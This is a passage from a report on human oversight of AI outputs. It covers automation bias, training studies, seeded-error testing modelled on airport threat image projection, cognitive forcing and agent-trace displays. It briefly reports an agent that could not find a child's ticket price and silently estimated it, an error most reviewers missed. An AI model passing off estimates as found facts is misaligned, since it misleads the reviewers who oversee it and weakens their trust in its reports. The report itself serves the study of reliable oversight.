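| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Correct outputs flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 209 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 13% |

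After the course, the reviewer caught ten more errors but also raised 114 more false alarms, which would take more than 11 hours to settle at six minutes each. Simply telling the reviewer to flag more would have had the same effect. If the course had taught the reviewer to recognise errors, the catch rate could have reached 60% with false alarms still at 10%, for a d' of about 1.53.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The students were given eight math puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and half of the answers were wrong. Before starting, one randomly chosen group spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The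 other group read only a short general introduction.

Students who had read the text rejected 51% of the wrong answers, against 44% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, against 19%, a statistically significant difference. Taken at face value, those averages give a d' of about 0.37 with the text and 0.73 without it. With so few students, the drop may not be real, but I see no sign that the text helped them tell wrong answers from correct ones.

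The students' next choices support this reading. After rejecting ChatGPT's answer, they had to choose among four others. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then chose the right one in 22 of those cases, or 32%. Random guessing would have given 25%. Many students probably rejected a wrong answer without seeing what was wrong with it.

The text was too short to be a fair test of a 20-hour course, but many organisations' AI training is closer to four minutes of reading than to 20 hours in a classroom. The students who read the text also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so a feedback form would have made the training look successful.

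### Warnings about error

The simplest way to train reviewers is to tell them that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants played the part of clinicians and classified invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether they had more dark or light cells. A supposed AI labelled each of 60 samples and got ten wrong, always the ones with the same close ratio of dark to light cells. Anyone who looked carefully could see these errors.

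In the first experiment, one group learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two experiments, the warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of the ten critical samples that participants misclassified while the AI was on.

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" (students) | 13% | 29% | not tested |
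| 2: general warning (online participants) | 17% | about 30% | not tested |
| 3: general warning (online participants) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The same general warning cut errors by nearly half in the second experiment and did almost nothing in the third. Only the third experiment included people who worked without an AI, and they hardly ever got these samples wrong. So even in the experiments with better results, warned participants probably made several times as many errors as they would have made without an AI.

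The warning in the third experiment did have some effect after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had worked with the AI without a warning kept making its mistake in 24% of the critical samples, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning. The 15% rate was not significantly different from the 6% among people who had never seen the AI's advice. A warning may do more to stop people from repeating an AI's mistakes later than to stop them from following its advice at the time.

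People can follow wrong advice even when they know the AI makes mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned participants who answered the question said they had noticed errors. On average, they estimated the error rate at 19%, close to the true rate of 17%, but knowing this didn't help them on the samples where the AI was wrong.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the same mismatch in a simple flight simulation. A monitoring aid told students when an event needed a response and what to do. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments six times, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. Yet the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

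A warning therefore tells most people something they already believe. It can also prompt them to check, but whether checking helps depends on what they find. People could see the answer when they looked at the tissue samples again, and in the first experiment the warning reduced errors on the critical samples without making people reject correct labels on the others. Checking an answer to the Estonian puzzles meant solving a hard problem, and students who had read about ChatGPT's limits mostly just rejected more answers.

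In some jobs, training does prompt people to check an AI system's work. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Those who had read about possible system errors checked more of the underlying information, but those reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. People who checked more also picked more suitable applicants, though this is a correlation, and careful people may do both.

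General calls for scepticism, which don't help people decide what to doubt, have done less well. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told some participants in two image-sorting tasks to stay sceptical and review every piece of AI advice, and lowered the quality of the advice partway through. The instruction did not improve performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary by their research centre, TRR 318.

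### Practice with real failures

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in beginners and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Their explanation is that people who have several things to do at once withdraw attention from whatever the machine seems to be handling. If that is right, a course that lowers a reviewer's trust in the machine does not restore that attention.

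Manzey had himself helped run an experiment in which training made a large difference. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and to cross-check it. Half of the students also saw it fail during training, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults. After each training session they heard how many faults they had detected.

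In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. That fault was missed by 80% of the students who had only heard that the aid could fail, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The whole experiment had 23 usable participants, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

The aid then handled two more faults and stayed silent again on the thirteenth. This time 22% of the first group missed it, against 18% of the second. The students had learned about as much from a single failure on the job as from the training. The advantage of the training was that the first failure happened during practice, where it could do no harm. Without such training, a reviewer in a hospital would first encounter a failure while working on a real patient's case.

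For the last fault, the aid did raise an alarm but gave a false diagnosis. About three quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, and those who had experienced failures did no better than the others. In automation bias terms, the practice had reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the reverse pattern in checking. Students who had met false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

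People seem to learn to distrust a machine one function at a time. This is sensible, since a machine may be good at one thing and bad at another, but it makes training laborious because the trainer has to identify and stage every important type of failure. The spacecraft aid could fail in two ways, whereas a language model that summarises medical records can leave out a diagnosis, invent one, attach it to the wrong relative or get a dose wrong. Practice with one of these errors may do little to help reviewers catch the others.

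Thorough checking mattered. On the earlier faults, students who avoided the wrong repair had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, while those who ordered it had looked at 49%. But about a fifth of those who ordered it had just called up all the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was false. These students needed help interpreting the readings rather than a course on the importance of checking.

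Instruction can also help somewhat without staged failures. In a flight-simulation study that Kupfer and colleagues describe, participants who were taught what automation bias is and told to verify the system's output did better than both a control group and participants who were only prompted to verify. This may be because the instruction also gave them a reason to check. Having a second crew member gave no protection. Skitka describes a crew study with much the same design.

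Parasuraman and Manzey claimed that automation bias "cannot be prevented", which is easily misread as "cannot be reduced". The contrary results mostly contradict only that second, stronger claim, which is false. None of these studies eliminated the bias. After practice, nearly one student in five still missed a silent fault, and warned participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments still adopted wrong labels. But reducing missed faults from 80% to 18% would be a large improvement in most workplaces, even if it only covers one type of error.

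### Instruction in visible signs

The clearest success came from teaching people what to look for. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 intelligence analysts who worked for the United States government. Each analyst judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute presentation, and then judged another 40. The presentation used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to illustrate five kinds of flaw:

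- impossible anatomy, such as malformed hands or teeth
- stylistic oddities, such as waxy skin
- objects that could not work, including garbled text
- violations of physics, such as inconsistent shadows
- scenes that make no cultural or historical sense

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points after training, from a baseline of 72%, mostly because of a 14-point rise on real photographs. Their own figures suggest a smaller gain, averaging between 5 and 6 points across two groups of analysts. One group judged image set A before training and set B after it, and improved by about 1 point. The other group judged the sets in the opposite order and improved by about 10.

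The reported 9 points are the difference between the two groups' gains. If set A was easier, the first group moved on to harder images and the second to easier ones, so their gains would differ even if the training had no effect. The result for portraits shows this problem, because analysts classified 69% of portraits correctly before the training and the reported gain of 40 points would take them above 100%.

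The paper's signal detection analysis avoids this flaw because it averages over both orders. It found that the analysts got better at telling AI-generated images from real ones (d' rose by 0.36, p = 0.003), with only a small and statistically insignificant shift towards calling images AI-generated. When the accuracy figures are averaged in the same way, the catch rate rises from about 78% to 86%, and the false alarm rate on real photographs falls from about 36% to 33%.

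Everyone had already judged 40 images before the second round, so practice may account for part of the gain. The second round came straight after the presentation, and nobody tested the analysts again weeks later. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained about 9 points and those with more than a year of it gained 2, but each group had only about ten people.

Other image training has increased both correct detections and false alarms. Kamali and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others (2025) in which training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. They add that later training with face portraits consistently had the same drawback. People can still get better at telling fakes from real images when their false alarms rise. If viewers went from catching 60% of the fakes with 20% false alarms to catching 80% with 25%, their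 d' would rise from about 1.1 to 1.5, though they would also be more inclined to call any image fake.

Kamali and colleagues suggest that their analysts avoided the side effect because they saw many examples from several image generators. The real photographs in the presentation probably helped too. The trainers chose photographs with blemishes from compression or poor focus, to teach analysts that an oddity alone does not make an image fake. They also taught analysts to look for things that AI usually cannot produce, which gives a reviewer reasons to accept an image as well as to reject one. Most courses on AI errors teach only reasons to reject.

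Seeing a few examples may be enough to help people tell AI-generated images from real ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), it raised people's accuracy on AI-generated images from 42% to 56%, and on real ones from 78% to 82%. Calculated from those figures, d', a measure of how well people distinguish the two, nearly doubled from about 0.56 to 1.06. But people who had seen the examples still mistook 44% of the AI-generated images for real ones.

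### When training should work

These results fit together if training works by teaching people to find and use signs of error. It can then help only when an error leaves a sign that people can perceive. Anyone could see which colour most of the cells in the tissue samples were, and the spacecraft students could call up readings that showed a diagnosis was false. A reviewer who had only the finished note could not tell that the word "null" was missing.

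The sign that reviewers learn to spot must also keep appearing in the AI's errors. Suppose a course teaches reviewers to spot a flaw that appears in half of an AI's errors, and they learn it perfectly. By the earlier formula for the highest possible catch rate, they catch about 53% of all errors if they flag 5% of correct outputs. The developer then releases a new version that shows the flaw in only a tenth of its errors, and the same reviewers catch about 15%, even though they have forgotten nothing. They may even feel more confident, because they see so few of the flaws they learned to look for.

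Image generators are probably leaving fewer detectable traces as they improve. The analysts trained on systems from 2024. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports that in recent studies, people telling real images, texts and recordings from AI-generated ones were only slightly more accurate than guessing. Newer systems are not always harder to detect, and Kamali and colleagues mention a newer face generator that left more obvious traces than its predecessor. But a course based on the traces of today's systems needs regular revision, and eventually there may be too few traces left to teach.

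Some signs of error stay the same when the AI model changes. For example, a summary that lists diabetes conflicts with a hospital letter that mentions only tonsillitis. When reviewers have the source, training them to compare the output with it should therefore stay useful for longer than training them to recognize typical AI mistakes.

People must also be able to learn the sign, so they need to find out which outputs were wrong. The spacecraft students heard how many faults they had detected, and the programmers in the coding experiment improved after seeing how their first solutions had done. Lists of tips work less well. Kamali and colleagues cite one study in which a written checklist of visual cues, without examples or feedback, made no significant difference. They also cite a comparison of five ways to teach people about AI-generated images, in which examples with explanations did better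 than practice with feedback. Learners also see the right answer in an example with the flaw marked, without having to guess first.

Finally, the reviewer needs time to look. The analysts took an average of 27 seconds per image and could have taken 45. But time helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Puppart and Aru's students accepted fewer wrong answers the longer they spent on them, but the students who spent longest on correct answers also rejected more of those.

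## How can an organisation tell whether training will help?

Training can help only with errors that leave a sign reviewers can find and learn to recognise. To test whether its own AI's errors do, an organisation can mix outputs it knows to be wrong, called seeded errors, with outputs it knows to be correct, and count how many of the wrong ones its reviewers catch. It can then change the review conditions one at a time to work out why reviewers miss the rest.

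### A test in four steps

Suppose a hospital wants to know why its staff miss errors in AI summaries of patients' letters. It first measures the catch rate in ordinary work, with the usual queue and deadlines. Then it gives reviewers as long as they like and tells them that some summaries contain errors. Next it adds evidence that they normally lack, here the original letter. Finally, it gives the same material and unlimited time to the best expert it can find. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

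| Condition | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination, d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 30% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Unlimited time and a warning | 45% | 11% | 1.1 |
| Unlimited time, a warning and the letter | 80% | 6% | 2.4 |
| Best expert, same conditions | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |

If reviewers do much better with more time and a warning, they could have caught the errors with the documents they had, and the problem is attention or time. Giving some reviewers the warning without the extra time shows which it is. If reviewers improve sharply once they have the letter, they were missing evidence, which training cannot supply. If the expert then does better still, the reviewers lack knowledge, and training may close that gap if they can learn the material in the time available.

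If the best expert with unlimited time still misses the errors, more training for ordinary reviewers will not help.

The hospital should also have the expert review some summaries without the letter. If the expert does no better than the staff, training is pointless as long as the job stays as it is. But an expert who catches 75% of the errors has found signs in the summary itself, such as an implausible dose, and a course could try to teach those.

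The warning and the extra time raised the catch rate by half, but they also raised the false alarm rate, and d' did not change. The staff had become more suspicious without getting better at telling errors from correct output.

Reviewers can't judge an error afresh once they have seen it, so each condition needs different errors, which the hospital should assign at random. Otherwise an easy batch can look like an improvement, a problem that affected the intelligence analysts' accuracy figures.

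### Realistic errors that do no harm

The best seeded errors are copies of mistakes that the same AI system has made, in the version and settings now in use. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on false matches from commercial face recognition systems, in which the software takes two different people for the same person. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but people found the remaining ones harder to spot. Even systems of comparable accuracy differed in how easily people could catch their errors. Seeded errors from an older version or a different system may therefore give the wrong catch rate.

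Invented errors also tend to be additions, because additions are easy to think of. Omissions may be much harder to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. These reviewers were AI systems, but a person reading a note without the word "null" also has to notice something that is missing.

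Someone also has to confirm that each seeded output is wrong and each control is correct. This person should label each error by what a reviewer needs to spot it, and keep those that require outside evidence or specialist knowledge, because a test without them cannot detect a structural failure.

Most of the test can use copies of closed cases, where a missed error affects nobody. Only ordinary work has to be measured in the live queue, where the software must track every seed. Whatever the reviewer decides, the software should block the false version from the patient's record, tell the reviewer at once that it was a test and return the genuine output for normal review. Someone outside the review team should check at the end of each day that no seed has reached a patient's record.

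Regulators and policy researchers have begun to propose such tests for AI. The UK data protection regulator's guidance, ICO's *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that both automatic monitors and human reviewers miss at AI developers.

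### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded errors to test the people who screen baggage. The method, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again with the fake image removed. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few fake threats must take more training.

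Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether the scores predict how well screeners catch real prohibited items. They analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, together with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fake threats also caught more real items. For each standard deviation increase in the score, a screener's odds of catching the item in a covert test rose by nearly 50%. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fake ones. An organisation can therefore use the scores to compare screeners and track changes in performance, but the scores overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

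Ranking individual screeners requires many fake threat images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

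Over the years, screeners caught more of the fake threats and their scores bunched together near the top, so ranking the screeners took even more images. The data cannot show how much of the improvement came from greater skill and how much from learning to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

The airport data also lacked a false alarm rate. The system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners had rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid but nothing more serious. A high score could therefore reflect a tendency to reject bags as well as skill.

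Some fake threats also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. About a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software had inserted the threat among loose items in a tray (65% of images) than inside a bag (8%).

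A follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), measured how much this matters by having 83 screeners search the same images. They caught threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them about 6.5 percentage points more often. But only about one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Imperfect seeds can still make a useful test if most of them look real.

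### Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) applied the method to an AI judge that scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored the videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong and to verify its scores, but did not tell them about the planted errors.

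The researchers planted 34 errors and discarded eight because the raters had no clear consensus or because seeing the error required knowledge from outside the video. These are the catch rates for the other 26:

| Planted errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| All | 44% |
| Score too high | 51% |
| Score too low | 40% |
| Wrong by 2 points | 29% |
| Wrong by 3 points | 41% |
| Wrong by 4 points | 55% |

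The false alarm rate was 10%, which gives a d' of about 1.1. Even when the AI's score was wrong by four points, the largest error the scale allows, the raters missed the error 45% of the time.

Missing evidence is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers kept only errors that could be detected from the video. Inattention may be part of the reason. Honest disagreement may also have contributed, since the raters' own scores agreed only moderately and a single researcher, who had read the AI's comments, decided which scores were right. The study would have needed one condition with an explicit warning and another with a better expert to distinguish between these explanations.

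The researchers discarded errors that required outside knowledge, which also removed the failures that a diagnostic test most needs to include. One such failure still appeared, in a video that the AI had scored correctly. The narrator of a biology lesson placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. More time would probably not have helped these raters, but a biologist would have seen the mistake. The "best available expert" must therefore be an expert in the subject of the error.

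An organisation also needs to decide carefully what counts as a catch. The raters revised their own scores in only 21% of cases with a planted error, barely more than the 17% for correct AI scores. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that detection often does not lead to revision, but the raters had scored the videos before they saw the AI's answers, so those who spotted a wrong AI score had good reason to keep their own. Counting only revisions would have badly underestimated the catch rate.

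### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 30 seeded errors, or 40%. The true catch rate could be quite different, because another 30 errors would give another result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible rates:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.40, n = 30 and z = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the range runs from about 25% to 58%.

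Now suppose the reviewers take a course and catch 18 of the next 30 errors. Their catch rate has risen from 40% to 60%, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time even if the course had done nothing. A small pilot like this cannot show that training worked.

The number of seeded errors needed for each measurement, before and after, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

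where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for an effect to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, an organisation needs about 385 seeded errors before the course and 385 after it. A rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 each time.

If seeds made up 2% of the queue of 400 outputs described earlier, a reviewer would see eight per shift. Reaching 385 seeds would take one reviewer about 48 shifts and a team of eight about six.

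The formula also assumes that every seeded error is a separate trial. If the trained and untrained groups consist of different people who each see 30 seeds, the results partly reflect who happened to be in which group. If 5% of the variation is between reviewers, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, to about 940 per group. Testing the same people before and after training avoids much of this problem, though they may improve through practice alone. The seeded errors also need to vary, because a test in which thirty reviewers all miss the same error shows little about how well they catch others.

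Finding a structural failure takes far fewer seeded errors than evaluating a course, because the differences in catch rate tend to be large. If reviewers catch 12 of 30 errors without the source document and 26 of 30 with it, the plausible ranges for the true catch rates are 25% to 58% and 70% to 95%, which do not overlap. If the best expert catches none of 30, the expert's true catch rate is probably below 12%. An organisation can therefore learn in a week or two that a course is the wrong remedy, although it might need months to show that a course produced a modest gain.

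### Measures that mislead on their own

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, does not measure how well they catch errors. It is the most common of the measures that most organisations already have, and it takes less work than seeding errors. Reviewer A in the earlier table overrode 194 of 1,000 outputs, catching 42 of the 50 errors and flagging 152 correct outputs. Someone who rejected 194 outputs at random would have the same override rate but catch only about ten errors.

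Review times can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. If a proper check takes six minutes and the typical review lasts 40 seconds, most reviewers aren't checking properly. Long reviews are much weaker evidence of proper checking, because confused reviewers are slow too. Reviewers' own accounts are weaker still, since participants in the coding experiment missed errors while feeling confident.

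Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out conditions for effective human oversight of AI in software security, each with an indicator that would show whether an organisation meets it. In shortened form:

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and practises regularly | Unaided catch rate on seeded faults |
| Time | The time available exceeds what a competent reviewer needs | Typical review time against time available; length of the queue |
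| Information | The reviewer sees the evidence, its origin, the AI's uncertainty and the limits on what it may do | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement before verdict | The reviewer records a view before seeing the AI's | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | The reviewer meets seeded faults and varying reliability | Catch rate over time; override rate against the AI's measured error rate |
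| Organisational independence | The reviewer and the person accountable do not belong to the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | The reviewer can stop the system before harm occurs | Time to halt in drills |

Nobody has yet tested the proposed table as a whole, but it uses the easy numbers sensibly by comparing each with something else. For example, it compares the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. Ghanem adds that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is fair only if the record is long. If an AI is wrong once in 200 outputs, a reviewer who sees 100 has about a 61% chance of seeing no errors.

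The catch rate in the competence row should be measured *unaided*, because reviewers often work with automatic checkers that can fail. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that detects 99.3% of errors while its checker works and 21.5% when the checker first breaks down. A test run only while the checker works would not reveal this drop.

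An organisation could tick every item on an oversight checklist even if its reviewers catch no errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of possible items, such as whether the overseer has received adequate training. Organisations that have to demonstrate oversight will still be tempted by checklists because they are cheaper than tests. Testing whether people detect wrong outputs would reveal that reviewers are missing errors, but it takes money and people trained in experimental methods. The results may not carry over to another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test.

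### Do reviewers behave differently when they expect a test?

Seeding work with known errors to measure reviewers' catch rate probably also raises that rate. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers added displays that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare. The catch rate may fall again when the seeding stops.

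Airports deal with this by testing screeners continuously. Screeners know that the system inserts fake threats, but not when, and the low, constant rate makes the test part of ordinary work. An employer can likewise tell its reviewers that some errors are planted.

If reviewers are more careful because they expect a test, the measured catch rate for ordinary work will be too high, and the organisation will underestimate how many errors they miss through inattention. This hardly affects the later steps of the diagnosis, because in those steps reviewers already know that errors are present, and even a careful reviewer can't see a missing word without the source.

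Constant testing may also teach screeners a bad habit. Buser and colleagues warn that those who see only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no fake in it. They recommend adding frequent covert tests with real items.

### Errors nobody thought to seed

The other objection is that seeded errors resemble only known failures. Becker and colleagues also found evidence for this in another experiment, where people searched for both Ts and Os. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often and did not examine more of the display, which may explain the result. Reviewers whose seeded errors are all invented diagnoses may get better at catching those while still overlooking missing diagnoses,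 and their rising scores would hide the problem.

An organisation can check how well its seeded errors represent real ones by having an expert with full evidence re-examine a random sample of outputs that reviewers have already handled. Ghanem proposes a ratio that suits this check. It divides the miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on independently seeded ones. If reviewers miss 70% of the real errors and 40% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 1.75, and the seeded errors are too easy or of the wrong kind. The audit takes a lot of expert work when errors are rare, since 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong once in 200 contain only about five errors.

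Errors that come to light in normal work are an easier source of seeds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record when they discover each defect in AI-generated work: during review, after review but before use, or after use. Every defect found after a reviewer approved it is a real miss, and the organisation can add a copy of it to the next set of seeds. Ghanem also advises keeping the set secret, changing it regularly and measuring again after every change of model. Errors that nobody discovers will be missing from the records and the seeds, so a good catch rate applies only to the kinds of error that someone has found before.

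## Can the review task be redesigned so that errors become visible?

In the invented hospital test, a warning and unlimited time helped reviewers a little, and the original letter helped them far more. An organisation that sees a similar pattern can redesign the review to make reviewers put more effort into the material they already have, or to give them new evidence about the case. Extra effort can only bring reviewers closer to the highest catch rate possible with that material, while new evidence raises that limit.

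### Making reviewers think before they accept

Cognitive forcing makes people put more effort into a decision by interrupting their quick judgement. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where the interruption may be a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided early support for using it with AI advice. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. In some designs, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the three forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

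| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right choices, but people working alone still chose correctly almost twice as often. Over all the meals, forcing made no real difference. The totals imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing (about 67% correct) than with an explanation alone (72%), so part of the gain probably came from following the AI less in general.

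Later results are mixed. Judging first did not protect participants in the heart-sound trial. In a study of 373 people cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

Whether reviewers judge a case before or after seeing the AI's answer seems to matter, but both orders can lead to errors. In one of the 35 studies reviewed in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), radiologists and heart specialists who saw the AI's answer first made more accurate diagnoses, but wrong answers also swayed them more. Those who judged first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes, and tended to trust the AI too much after it agreed with them.

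The question reviewers have to answer may matter more than how much thinking it takes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Before deciding, some participants had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Adding the second question brought no further benefit.

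Users still found the question about a changed step more helpful. In the meal experiment, too, the people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chooses a design by asking its reviewers which they prefer may therefore pick the weaker one.

### Explaining the AI's answer

Many designers have tried to help reviewers by adding explanations to the AI's suggestions. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make people more willing to accept a system, but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. In one study they reviewed, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps that highlighted the areas behind the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In another, 41 people screened chemotherapy prescriptions with four types of explanation,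 and none significantly improved how well they spotted wrong recommendations.

Changing the length of the explanation does not reliably help reviewers catch AI errors. Complex explanations increased the mental load of 1,403 people choosing job candidates. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong.

An AI's explanation usually comes from the same system as its answer. If the AI has misread a scan, its explanation is likely to repeat the misreading. The reviewer then has more to read but no independent information to check the answer against.

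Some explanations do help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A route drawn through a maze meets this condition because checking whether the line crosses a wall is easier than finding the way out. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and others in which radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

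The experiments may also overstate how often working professionals defer to an AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies with stronger effects used paid online workers who had no stake in the decisions they made.

### Showing more of the AI's work

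An AI agent's log, also called a trace, could give a reviewer more to check than a short explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how best to present these logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser.

The first study used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

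The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Participants who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

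The third study compared the old display with a new interface that linked the checklist to the full trace. Participants judged 48 answers with each, half of them wrong.

| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers flagged | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
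| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

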